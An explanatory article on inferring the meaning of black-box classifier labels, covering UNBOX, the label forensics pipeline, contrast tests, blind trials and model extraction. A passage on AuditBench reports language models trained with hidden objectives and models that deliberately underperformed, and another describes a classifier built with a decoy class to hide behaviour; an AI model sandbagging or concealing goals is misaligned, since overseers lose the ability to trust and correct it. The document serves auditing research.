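The trend shows whether the last change helped, and the intensity shows how much improvement is still needed. UNBOX converts both into short written instructions, for example to continue in the same direction with small adjustments. One language model reads the instructions and suggests a change to the description, and another rewrites the description. Suppose the running average is 0.0002 and a new description scores 0.003. The target almost certainly still returns another class, but the probability is 15 times the running average, so UNBOX continues in that direction.

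UNBOX also keeps a record of what has worked. When a description scores at least 0.01, UNBOX generates an image from each meaningful word in it and tests the words separately. The five words with the highest probabilities become the final answer, which can therefore include several aspects of a class. For "dog sled", the words might cover huskies, snow and the sled.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on 30 ImageNet classes, using two networks with different designs, ResNet50 and ViT. They measured fidelity as the similarity in meaning between the five words and the class name, so a score of 0.64 does not mean that 64% of the names were right. "Fidelity" has a different meaning in model extraction. The table compares UNBOX with methods that have more access.

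| Method | Access required | ResNet50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | Weights and images | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| UNBOX | Scores | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Random words | None | 0.03 | 0.03 |

UNBOX did best on ViT and second best on ResNet50. A low score may mean that the search failed, as it did for "howler monkey", where the classifier seems to depend on textures that are hard to put into words. It may also mean that the classifier has learned something other than what the class name suggests, in which case an accurate description of the learned concept would score low because it doesn't match the intended one. For example, ResNet50's "snorkel" class responded to water, waves and marine animals, and ViT's "space bar" class responded to scenes of people typing, whether or not the key was visible.

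A separate experiment gives better evidence that the words describe what a classifier has learned. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so classifiers tend to learn the background. Starting from "a picture of a bird", UNBOX produced "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues used these words to find training images with the unusual background and retrained the classifier to do better on them. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 88.6%, close to the 89.9% reached with the true group labels.

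UNBOX searches for up to 1,000 steps per class, at about 15 seconds per step on two H100 processors, and stops early if ten images in a row get the right label. Running all 1,000 steps takes a little over four hours for one class, or about 174 days for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

This stopping rule is the only part of UNBOX that would work unchanged with labels alone. A label-only version would have no way to distinguish an improvement from a step in the wrong direction until a generated image happened to get the label. It would also lose most of the record of useful words, which includes words with probabilities as low as 0.01. In a test on ten classes, removing this record lowered the similarity to the class names from 0.90 to 0.50.

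A label-only version could make up for some of this by starting from many descriptions, so that at least one image is likely to get the label. It could then generate 20 images per description and use the share that get the label as a score. The score's standard error would be up to 0.11, and 1,000 steps would take 20,000 queries per class instead of roughly 1,000 plus the tests of single words. Domain Bridge already scores descriptions this way, and Du and colleagues work under the same restriction with text classifiers.

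## How does label forensics infer what a text label means?

Du and colleagues' pipeline is roughly a text version of Domain Bridge, which works on images. For each label, it produces typical sentences and a program that writes variations on them. A language model then condenses the sentences into a word or two, such as "joy, cheerfulness".

### The pipeline

1. Pick words from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, and have a language model write sentences around them.
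2. Submit the sentences to the target and sort them by the label that comes back.
3. Find more sentences for any label that has too few.
4. Convert each sentence into numbers, add random noise, turn the noisy numbers back into sentences, and check whether these get the same label.
5. Score each original sentence by how much noise its label survives and how typical the sentence is of its label.
6. Keep the K sentences with the best scores.
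7. Ask a language model for short descriptions of what these sentences have in common.
8. Use an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, to count how many of the sentences fit each description.

An investigator who starts from a dictionary doesn't have to guess the classifier's subject first, but the choice of words limits what the pipeline can find. WordNet is in English, and one of the classifiers that Du and colleagues tested is multilingual, so their sentences don't test how it treats other languages. Dictionary words also rarely lead to sentences with web links or misspellings, so the pipeline could not discover that a spam filter had learned to detect links unless sentences containing links were added. Du and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the jailbreak detector and had to bring in sentences from elsewhere. An investigator who did not already suspect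 what the label meant might not have known where to look for them.

Text can't be changed in small steps, so step 4 works with the numbers that make up the sentence's embedding. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Du and colleagues convert sentences to embeddings and back with a paraphrasing model based on T5, a language model with a separate encoder and decoder. Models with only a decoder, such as GPT, cannot take an outside embedding as input in this way.

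### The sampling radius

Sentences differ in how much rewording they can take before their label changes. Du and colleagues measure this with the sampling radius, α(s, η), which is the largest noise level α at which at least a share η of the variations on sentence s keep its label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation α for every number in the embedding.

The program finds the radius by voting and bisection. At each noise level, it generates m variations and counts how many keep the label. If the share is at least η, it tries more noise; otherwise, it tries less.

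Suppose α can range from 0 to 1, η is 0.9 and m is 50. A noise level then passes if at least 45 of the 50 variations keep the label. With invented counts, the search might begin like this:

| Step | Noise level α | Variations that keep the label | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 31 of 50 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 47 of 50 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 43 of 50 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 46 of 50 | 0.3125 to 0.375 |

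The published procedure stops once the range is no wider than 0.001, which takes ten steps here. Measuring one sentence therefore takes 500 queries, plus one for the label of the sentence without noise. At that rate, 1,000 candidate sentences would take about half a million queries. Du and colleagues report no query total. Anyone can query a downloaded model that often, but a service that allows 1,000 queries would let a user measure only one sentence.

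The last few steps of the search add little. With 50 variations, a noise level at which the true share is only 85% would still pass about 22% of the time, and one such mistake sends the search into the wrong half of the range. Five steps would give a nearly as reliable radius using half as many queries.

The radius also depends on the decoder. If the decoder turns ten slightly different embeddings into the same sentence, the ten queries test only one sentence, and the label looks more robust than it is. The published code also compares the labels of the variations with the label of the decoded sentence, not the original. If decoding alone turns a spam message into one that the target accepts, the code measures how robust the target's acceptance of the paraphrase is, but attributes the result to a sentence in the spam pool.

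### What the score rewards

The score for a sentence s with label y is

R(s) = α(s, η) + λ · cos(z, c_y) + γ · (1 − max cos(z, c_other))

Here z is the sentence's embedding, averaged over its words, and c_y is the center of label y, the average embedding of the sentences that got that label. The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The second term therefore rewards closeness to the label's own center, and the third rewards distance from the nearest center of any other label. The constants λ and γ weight these two terms.

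Du and colleagues want the chosen sentences to be precise, meaning that the target reliably gives them the label, and general, meaning that they cover the label's whole range. The score serves precision much better than generality, because it favours typical sentences and gives an unusual sentence no credit for covering a part of the label that no other sentence covers. In Domain Bridge, Zhang and colleagues instead subtracted a cosine similarity to favour descriptions that produce varied images.

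A center can also represent a label poorly when the label covers several distinct kinds of text. If a toxicity label covers both insults and threats, its center lies between them, and a vague mixture of the two may score higher than a clear example of either.

The pipeline's selection step does not correct this. It chooses the K sentences with the largest total score. Since each sentence's score does not depend on which others are selected, it always chooses the K highest-scoring sentences, however similar they are. The table shows an invented example for a spam label, with λ = γ = 1.

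| Sentence | Radius | Cosine with own center | Cosine with other center | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You have won a prize, claim it now | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| You have won a free holiday | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 2.08 |
| Claim your free gift card today | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 2.04 |
| Cheap pills, no prescription needed | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.67 |
| Your account is locked, send your password | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.50 |

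With K = 3, the pipeline keeps the three messages about prizes and gifts. A language model given only these would reasonably describe the label as "prizes", although the target also applies the label to advertisements for pills and attempts to steal passwords.

A simple fix would be to choose the sentences one at a time, subtracting from each candidate's score its highest similarity to any sentence already chosen. Suppose the three prize messages have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and all other pairs have 0.2. The first choice is still the top prize message. The other two prize messages then fall to 1.18 and 1.14, so the second choice is the pills message, at 1.67 − 0.2 = 1.47, and the third is the password request, at 1.30.

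Paraphrasing the chosen sentences cannot make up for missing variety, because a reworded prize message is still about a prize. In tests by Du and colleagues, the paraphrases used quite different wording but scored 0.93 to 0.95 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning on which identical texts score 1.

Du and colleagues checked how the chosen sentences were arranged by dividing the average distance between the centers of different labels by the average distance from a sentence to the center of its own label, with distance defined as 1 minus the cosine. The ratio ranged from 1.07 for the sentiment classifier to 1.92 for the spam filter, and they treat a ratio above 1 as a sign of meaningful structure.

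Sentences with no structure can pass this test. If each label had 100 sentences and every pair of sentences had a cosine of 0, each sentence would have a cosine of 1/√100 = 0.1 with its own label's center, and so a distance of 0.9 from it. The two centers would be a distance of 1 apart, giving a ratio of 1.11, which is higher than the lowest one reported. The spam filter's ratio of 1.92 is better evidence that its two labels differ.

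### Label consistency

For the main test, Du and colleagues drew 100 embeddings per label from the region they had reconstructed, decoded them into sentences, and counted how many of those sentences the target classifier assigned to that label.

| Classifier | Labels | Average consistency | Lowest label | Highest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 7 | 91.1% | 86% | 95% |
| Sentiment | 5 | 86.6% | 82% | 93% |
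| Spam | 2 | 96.0% | 93% | 99% |
| Jailbreak detection | 2 | 92.0% | 84% | 100% |
| Toxicity | 2 | 95.5% | 91% | 100% |

The average for the five classifiers is 92.24%. For a single label, a result of 84% based on 100 sentences has a margin of error of about 7 points.

High figures are likely because the method selects sentences by the target's own answers and sets the radius by checking whether variations on them keep the label. If η is 0.9, the search has already looked for a noise level at which about 90% of the variations would keep the label. The test therefore mainly confirms that the program can produce more of the sentences it was built to produce. This is still useful to someone who wants a supply of inputs for each label, perhaps to train a copy of the target.

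Consistency is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the target gives the label to ordinary sentences. The jailbreak detector seldom labeled the standard sentences as jailbreaks, so almost any set of sentences would have scored close to 100% for "clean". The 84% for the jailbreak label is more impressive, because a random sentence would rarely get that label. Similarly, an average of 91.1% across seven emotions is harder to reach by chance than 92.0% across two kinds of prompt.

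Du and colleagues attribute the lower figure for jailbreaks to an irregular boundary around harmful content. The paraphraser may also be partly responsible, because jailbreak prompts often depend on exact wording, which a model trained to write ordinary paraphrases could easily change.

### From sentences to descriptions

A label could have perfect consistency and a wrong description, since the consistency test uses only the sentences. The quality of the descriptions varied widely:

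| Classifier | Actual label | Inferred description |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Joy | joy, cheerfulness |
| Emotion | Fear | fear, danger |
| Emotion | Neutral | standards, balance |
| Sentiment | Very negative | theft, fraud |
| Sentiment | Negative | fatigue, weakened |
| Sentiment | Neutral | conventional, tradition |
| Sentiment | Positive | effectiveness, effort |
| Sentiment | Very positive | successful, happiness |
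| Spam | Legitimate | brightness, cleanliness |
| Spam | Spam | irrationality, trustlessness |
| Jailbreak detection | Clean | brightness, relaxation |
| Jailbreak detection | Jailbreak | fulfillment, prerequisites |
| Toxicity | Toxic | irrationality, harm |

The pipeline did best on emotions, probably because there are common nouns for them and a single sentence can express one. The sentiment descriptions are less exact. For example, "Theft, fraud" names two bad things but doesn't show that the label is a rating. The five descriptions still run recognizably from bad to good when read in order, so an investigator could probably guess the scale from the whole set.

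An investigator would have much more trouble with the other three classifiers. "Irrationality" appears for both spam and toxic text, and "brightness" for both legitimate messages and clean prompts. Du and colleagues find the words for spam intuitive, but they already knew that the label meant spam. Few people would guess a spam filter from "irrationality, trustlessness", and "fulfillment, prerequisites" doesn't suggest an attempt to get around a chatbot's safety rules. A prompt is a jailbreak mostly because of what its writer is trying to do, which is hard to express in a pair of nouns.

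The pipeline chooses among candidate descriptions by their entailment hit rate. For a description d and K chosen sentences,

H(d) = (1/K) Σₛ 1[e(s, d) ≥ 0.6]

where e(s, d) is the entailment model's score for whether sentence s implies d. If 17 of 20 sentences imply "joy", the hit rate is 0.85. But 19 of them might imply "feelings", which would then win with 0.95 even though it fits the other emotions just as well.

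Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that some measures researchers use to judge descriptions of single neurons don't penalize descriptions that are too broad. Their example is a neuron that responds only to cats and dogs. A measure that looks only at the inputs that activate the neuron gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet". Intersection over union, which also counts inputs that the description wrongly covers, gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" a score of 0.5.

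The same measure would work for labels. Suppose the emotion classifier has 20 chosen sentences for each of its seven labels. The description "joy" fits 17 of the joy label's sentences and 3 of the other 120, so it scores 17/(20 + 3) = 0.74. The description "feelings" fits 19 of the joy label's sentences and 90 of the others, so it scores 19/(20 + 90) = 0.17. This needs no further queries because the pipeline already has the sentences for the other labels. Oikarinen and colleagues also advise testing a description on inputs that weren't used to write it, but label forensics uses the same K sentences for both.

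An earlier method goes back to the model with new text. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, wanted to describe any function that turns a text into a number, such as a neuron in a language model. Their method, SASC, submits three-word sequences from a collection of texts and has a language model propose five descriptions of those with the highest responses. The language model then writes 20 new sentences for each description, half of them related to it and half unrelated. SASC picks the description with the largest value of

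score = (average response to related text − average response to unrelated text) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the responses to the original collection.

Singh and colleagues tested SASC on 54 functions built to respond to known subjects, such as sports or mathematics. It found the right subject 88% of the time, compared with 75% when they left out the test with new sentences. Accuracy fell to 67% when the three-word sequences came from a randomly chosen dataset. One wrong answer was "language" for a function that responded to ungrammatical text, another description that was too broad.

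An investigator who sees only hard labels could not rank the word sequences as SASC does, but could use a version of its final test. The score would be the share of related sentences that get the label minus the share of unrelated sentences that do. With 100 sentences of each kind, the score's standard error would be at most about 0.07, and the test would take 200 queries, less than half the number needed for one sampling radius in the earlier example.

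Such a test would expose an empty description. The jailbreak detector would probably label nearly all sentences about "brightness" or "relaxation" as clean, but it would do the same with the unrelated sentences, so the description would score close to zero. The test is worse at catching descriptions that are too narrow. For a spam filter, "prizes" could score as high as "spam", because the filter flags messages about prizes but not unrelated ones. Oikarinen and colleagues classify SASC's score as a variant of the mean activation difference, a measure that failed their checks.

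### The undocumented classifier on Hugging Face

Du and colleagues also applied their pipeline to the 0/1 text classifier with no documentation. Its name, "trained-mydata", does not indicate its task. The sentences they constructed for label 0 were mostly critical, such as "The company's new policy is quite nasty to employees." Those for label 1 were mostly favourable, including one about a surprisingly delicious meal. They concluded that the classifier classifies text by sentiment, with 0 for negative and 1 for positive.

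To check this, they compared the embeddings of these sentences with those for every label of the five known classifiers. The table lists the closest label from each classifier and its cosine similarity.

| Known classifier | Closest to label 0 | Closest to label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Very negative, 0.3585 | Very positive, 0.3158 |
| Spam | Legitimate, 0.3118 | Legitimate, 0.2357 |
| Toxicity | Non-toxic, 0.2760 | Non-toxic, 0.2332 |
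| Jailbreak detection | Clean, 0.1559 | Jailbreak, 0.2513 |
| Emotion | Sadness, 0.1472 | Anger, 0.2779 |

The two labels match opposite ends of the same scale. If each label's best match were picked at random from the 18 known labels, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

Each match is weak on its own. Label 0 is almost as similar to legitimate messages as to very negative text. Label 1, which is supposed to be positive, is closer to anger than to joy. These similarities may partly reflect the sentences' subjects and style, since the same method produced them all. The sentiment classifier also had five labels and the spam filter only two, so it had more chances of a close match. Some known label will always be the closest match, even if the target does something that none of the five classifiers do.

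Du and colleagues had no ground truth for this model, so sentiment remains a plausible guess. A classifier that detects complaints might give similar answers. Two of the three published examples for label 0 contain very rare words, "cryptical" and "ingratiatory", which may have affected the result. Submitting a few hundred ordinary reviews with known ratings would test the guess much more directly than comparing embeddings.

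### Later work

No replication or direct successor of the pipeline seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Related methods from that year start with more information about the classifier.

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a text classifier's internal activations to build short rules from variables named after ordinary words. Across six two-class tasks, a rule with one variable reproduced 76.7% of the classifier's decisions on average, and a rule with 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. Researchers can measure how much of the classifier's behavior these rules capture because a computer can run them on new text, whereas a phrase like "irrationality, harm" is too vague to test this way. Most of the useful information in the variables did not come from literal word matches in the text, so a list of trigger words would probably have been a poor substitute.

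In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to investigate 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. It could query the models but had no access to their weights. It started with the names of all 25 inputs and what the models predicted, which is much of the information that label forensics is meant to recover. The models also returned log-odds instead of bare labels. GPT-6 Astra used these to write formulas that accounted for an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs.

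Liu and Yang had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as a risk factor whose effect they had reversed. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60% of those failed a test that had been set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model. A language model that describes labels could make similar mistakes, and its wrong descriptions might sound as plausible as the right ones.

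Du and colleagues tested label forensics on five classifiers for which they knew what the developers intended each label to mean, but not exactly what the models had learned. A better test would use a classifier whose behavior is known. For example, a researcher could train one to return 1 for any sentence that mentions a delivery, confirm that it does so, and check whether the pipeline outputs "deliveries" or something like "movement, commerce".

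## How can one tell whether an inferred meaning is right?

A description of a label can fit every answer an investigator has collected and still be wrong. To check it, the investigator has to think of other descriptions that fit the same answers, then find inputs that match one description but not another.

### Why labels leave the meaning open

A classifier has to return a label even for inputs unlike anything in its training data. A spam filter that receives a line from a cookbook must call it spam or legitimate, and the answer can look like evidence of what the label means. In the corpus search by Zhang and colleagues, a category's scores for the two labels of a two-class model are shares of the same images, so they add up to 1 and even an irrelevant category scores at least 0.5 for one label. A score of 0.8 is therefore much weaker evidence of a label's meaning in a two-class model than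 in one with 1,000 classes. A useful description of a label also states the data domain it covers, as in "among text messages, label 1 means spam".

Two concepts can also agree on nearly every input an investigator is likely to try. *Machine Learning Driven Smishing Detection Framework for Mobile Security* (2024) uses a collection of 4,807 ordinary text messages and 362 fraudulent ones. Links appear in 25.13% of the fraudulent messages and 0.27% of the ordinary ones. "Fraudulent" and "contains a link" therefore differ on about 271 fraudulent messages without links and 13 ordinary messages with them. They agree on the other 94.5% of the collection, mainly because most messages are ordinary and have no link. Someone drawing messages at random would need about 400 to expect one ordinary message with a link. The share of spam that contains links can also be higher, as in *Clues in Tweets* (2022),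 where it was 64.72% of 21,918 spam messages that people had reported on Twitter.

A classifier can learn a different concept from the one its developer intended. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. An investigator who described its label as "ink marks" would be largely right about what it had learned, but would fail any test that compared the description with the developer's name for the class. D'Amour and colleagues also found that models trained in the same way from different random starting points can do equally well on ordinary test data but rely on different shortcuts, so a correct description of one version of a model may be wrong for the next.

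Carnemolla and colleagues partly allowed for this when they tested UNBOX, their method for describing image classes. They compared its words with captions of the training images as well as with the class names. For ResNet50, the similarity was 0.63 with the captions and 0.64 with the names. Captions describe what the classifier could have learned from, but not which parts of the images it uses.

### A contrast test

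Suppose label 1 of a text classifier might mean "spam" or "contains a link". The investigator writes 50 spam messages and 50 ordinary ones, makes one version of each with a link and one without, and submits all 200 versions. The table shows the labels to expect under each of four possible meanings.

| Message | Spam | Contains a link | Spam with a link | Spam or a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, with link | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
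| Spam, no link | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary, with link | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary, no link | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four meanings predict the same labels for spam with links and for ordinary messages without them, so one can tell them apart only by testing spam without links and ordinary messages with links. High label consistency, such as the 96% average that Du and colleagues report for a spam filter, cannot show which meaning is right if the test sentences contain few messages of these two kinds.

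Real results will rarely match one column exactly. Suppose the classifier returns 1 this often:

| | With link | Without link |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 49 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Ordinary | 15 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

Adding a link raises the share of 1s by 38 percentage points for spam and 28 for ordinary messages, an average of 33. Spam content raises it by 68 points with a link and 58 without, an average of 63. Each average has a margin of error of about 10 points. The simplest reading is that the classifier uses both links and spam content, and that spam content counts about twice as much as a link.

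The actual rule may also be more precise than the averages show, so the investigator should read the exceptions. If the 20 linkless spam messages that got label 0 all ask for passwords, the other label may mean "advertising or a link". The investigator needs new messages to test that idea, because it came from the old ones.

Adding a link also makes a message longer. The fraudulent messages in the 2024 collection averaged 149 characters and the ordinary ones 75, so a classifier might have learned to detect long messages. A third version of each message, with harmless text of the same length in place of the link, would test this. An unfamiliar link might also turn an ordinary message into one that most people would call spam, so people who haven't seen the classifier's outputs should check that each message still belongs in its group.

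Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate a similar test for text classifiers, using examples from the training data:

1. A language model reads the examples without their classes and proposes surface cues, each written as a short program that checks for the cue.
2. The system keeps the cues that are statistically associated with a class.
3. It looks at examples that contain a cue but belong to another class, like the ordinary messages with links. A classifier that relies on the cue should wrongly choose the associated class unusually often.
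4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the cue but keep the meaning. The short program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
5. The system measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated class falls.

The method was tested on classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. This association alone doesn't show that a classifier uses the word. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues that passed the statistical checks, and RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, relied on six. For sentiment classifiers, the method found no cue that the models relied on.

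An investigator who sees only labels could run the same test by counting how many rewritten texts change label. The count would miss cues that change the predicted probability but not the label.

### Testing a description with generated text

A contrast test needs at least two candidate meanings. Singh and colleagues' method, SASC, can test a single description by comparing responses to generated sentences that fit it with responses to generated sentences that do not. The table shows how often the chosen description was right for their 54 functions with known subjects.

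| Condition | With the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant source text | 88% | 75% |
| Source text from a random dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Noisy responses | 68% | 46% |

The test helped most when responses were noisy, but the noise affected only the search for candidate descriptions, so the test itself used clean data. Descriptions with higher scores were more likely to be right, so a low score is a useful warning that the description may be wrong.

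Singh and colleagues also compared SASC's descriptions of parts of BERT with descriptions written by people. SASC's description scored higher 61% of the time. This is weak evidence that its descriptions were better, because SASC picks the candidate with the highest score and the people couldn't choose theirs that way.

These functions returned numbers, whereas the hard-label version of the test compares two shares. Coincidences in the generated sentences can distort either version. Suppose a classifier detects only links, and 65% of the generated spam messages contain a link but none of the ordinary ones do. The description "spam" would score 0.65 and seem fairly well supported, even though it is wrong. The investigator would discover the mistake only by also testing "contains a link", which would score 1.

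Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests on generated text tend to favour descriptions that are too narrow. To check measures for such biases, they took the correct concept for many neurons and randomly removed half of its examples, or added as many wrong ones. A sound measure should give the altered concept a lower score. Only five of the 18 measures passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The mean activation difference, which resembles SASC's score, fell for only about 60% of neurons when the concept lost half its examples.

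One remedy they suggest is to combine generated text with existing text. Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that get the label, and generated text can measure it. Recall is the share of texts with the label that fit the description, which requires a collection that nobody wrote to match it. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a spam filter flags every generated message about prizes, but only 60 of the 200 real messages it flags are about prizes. As an inferred meaning, "prizes" then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.30, so its F1 is 0.46. If "spam" has a precision of 0.95 and fits 180 of the 200, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.92.

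### Predictions, rivals and "none of these"

A description should also let someone who has never queried the classifier predict its answers. One person could write new inputs without seeing the sentences behind the description, since the language model that wrote those sentences may favour certain subjects and phrases. Another person could then predict the labels from the description alone. The test should contain equal numbers of inputs from each label, because if 90% of inputs get label 0, someone who always guesses 0 will be right 90% of the time. If 85 of 100 predictions are correct, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 78% to 92%. A description that fits both labels equally well, like the one Domain Bridge gave both classes of a pneumonia detector, would lead to predictions no better than chance.

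Good predictions still don't rule out rival meanings, since "fraudulent" and "contains a link" agree on 94.5% of the messages in the 2024 collection. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that considers several descriptions of a language model's internal feature at once. For each description, it writes 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, measures the responses, and revises the description. The system first described one feature in terms of expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, then revised the description to reflect that the text was informal French.

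A revised description ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model wrote the descriptions. The system compared each original description with up to four revisions. With four, a revision would rank first 80% of the time even if all five descriptions were equally good. The French example is therefore better evidence that revision can help.

Comparing rivals can also produce false certainty. Suppose "spam" predicts the right label for 60 of 100 inputs on which it disagrees with "contains a link", and "contains a link" is right for the other 40. If the investigator assumes that one description is correct and that the classifier departs from it 10% of the time, the evidence favours "spam" by a factor of

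(0.9/0.1)^(60 − 40) = 9²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁹

But "spam" is right on only 60% of these inputs, far below the 90% expected if it were the correct description. Both descriptions are probably wrong. An investigator should therefore set a minimum standard in advance and answer "none of these" if no description meets it. Corpus search can return "not found", but the label forensics pipeline always returns its best candidate. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system reports several meanings when their descriptions perform about equally well.

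### Blind trials

The best test of a whole method is a blind trial, in which investigators examine models and only the organizers know the correct findings. *AuditBench* (2026) describes earlier trials of this kind on language models. In one, three of four teams found an objective that the organizers had trained into a model. In another, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The models in both trials returned text, which gives an investigator much more information than hard labels do.

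Organizers of a label forensics trial could train 20 classifiers on unusual concepts, confirm what each had learned, and let investigators see only the labels the classifiers output. They could include some classifiers trained on random labels, for which the correct answer would be "none of these". A judge would then try to match the investigators' descriptions to the classifiers without knowing which belonged to which. Even 17 correct answers out of 20 would leave a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%, so a convincing trial would need more classifiers than the five with known labels that Du and colleagues used.

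A check that takes less effort is to shuffle the descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) randomly reassigns descriptions among features of the same model to see whether the real ones fit better. In label forensics, the vague word "irrationality" appeared for both spam and toxic text, so swapping those two descriptions might make little difference to the fit.

Known answers can themselves be unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent explain the parts of language models that perform six tasks, and compared its explanations with those published by human experts. The agent seemed to do fairly well, but some of the published answers were doubtful. For example, researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but in a test on 150 texts, it attended most strongly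 to that word or fragment only 42% of the time.

The agent's language model, Claude Opus 4.1, also showed signs of having memorized published findings for at least one task, and could guess others from superficial clues. A version that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well as the full agent. Blind trials should therefore use newly invented concepts, because a language model could guess "sentiment" for a two-class model from the common uses of text classifiers, with little evidence from the model's labels.

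### A digit classifier that also recognized aircraft

Some labels have two unrelated meanings. To show how a developer might hide a classifier's purpose from their corpus search, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST and added 500 CIFAR-10 photographs of one kind of object to each digit's class. The class for "0" contained about 6,000 handwritten zeros and 500 photographs of airplanes. The classifier reached 99.2% accuracy, but the search described this class as "wing, airliner, warplane and airship", with a score of 0.745.

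The search could not have returned "handwritten zero", because ImageNet has no such category. Without the airplanes, it should have returned "not found", but Zhang and colleagues don't report running it on an ordinary digit classifier. A similar group of aircraft scored 0.90 for a classifier trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with about 4,500 pictures of each. The decoy was therefore weaker than a real airplane class, but still strong enough to make the search return the wrong meaning.

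The classifier's learned concept is roughly "a handwritten zero or an airplane", so "aircraft" is partly true of it. When a neuron responds to several concepts, Oikarinen and colleagues count a description that covers only one of them as too narrow. By that standard, "aircraft" and "zero" are both too narrow for this classifier.

Of the two answers, "zero" is more useful if the classifier's users send only digits, because it correctly predicts nearly every label, while "aircraft" explains none of them. "Zero" also better describes what the developer built the classifier to do. The airplanes matter more to someone looking for hidden behavior, since a developer could plant a harmful rule in the same way.

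This classifier gives everyone the same label for an airplane, unlike a company that gives auditors special answers. An investigator could therefore find both meanings through ordinary queries, but only by continuing to search after the first good match. The investigator could not detect the decoy from the other nine classes, because ten kinds of object are as plausible a set of classes as ten digits. Handwritten digits would probably score much higher than the aircraft did, but the investigator would have to think of submitting them.

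## Where do label forensics and model extraction overlap and differ?

The results of both model extraction and label forensics depend heavily on which inputs the querier thinks to submit, but the two differ in what the querier wants and therefore in which answers are useful. For example, someone could copy the digit classifier with the planted airplanes by submitting handwritten digits and training on the labels. The copy would probably classify digits well, but the person who made it would learn nothing about the airplanes. Corpus search found the airplanes but missed the digits.

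| | Model extraction | Label forensics |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A copy of the target's behavior, or its weights | The concept behind each label |
| Usual prior knowledge | The data domain, and often the meaning of the classes | Little more than the type of input, such as text or images |
| Choice of queries | Inputs whose labels the current copy cannot predict | Varied inputs first, then typical ones that keep their label |
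| Output | A working model | A description, example inputs, or both |
| Measure of success | Accuracy, fidelity, or the error in the weights | Label consistency, and how well the description predicts new labels |
| Typical failure | The copy is wrong on inputs unlike those submitted | The description is too broad, too narrow, or fits only the inputs tried |

Jagielski and colleagues advise assuming that an extractor usually knows as much about the domain as the model's designer. This is reasonable for a thief, who is unlikely to copy a service without knowing what it does. They add that a model's input features are usually harder to work out than its classes. Label forensics mostly avoids this problem because it deals with images and text, which an investigator can submit directly. A loan model that takes 25 unnamed numbers would be harder to investigate, because an outsider would not know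 whether the third number was an age or an income.

### Borderline and typical inputs

Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, gives the example of a fraud filter that rates each transaction's risk from 0 to 1 and accepts it if the risk is below a secret threshold. An extractor needs only the threshold, which bisection will find. An investigator who wants to know what "reject" means would learn more from transactions far above the threshold. Two transactions just either side of the threshold may look almost the same, so neither is a good example of its label.

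Information about the decision boundary can greatly reduce the number of queries an extractor needs. In Gaikwad's experiments on seven two-class tasks, some extractors received each label together with the nearest input that would get the other label. They needed up to 200 times fewer queries than a published method that used labels alone.

Label forensics favours the opposite kind of input. The sampling radius that Du and colleagues use favours sentences whose label stays the same under a lot of noise. Paraphrases of the sentences they chose kept the same label 100% of the time for all five classifiers. Such sentences illustrate a label well, but they barely improve a copy that already predicts their labels. If an extractor is 96% sure which of two labels will come back, the answer carries about 0.24 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for an input equally likely to get either label.

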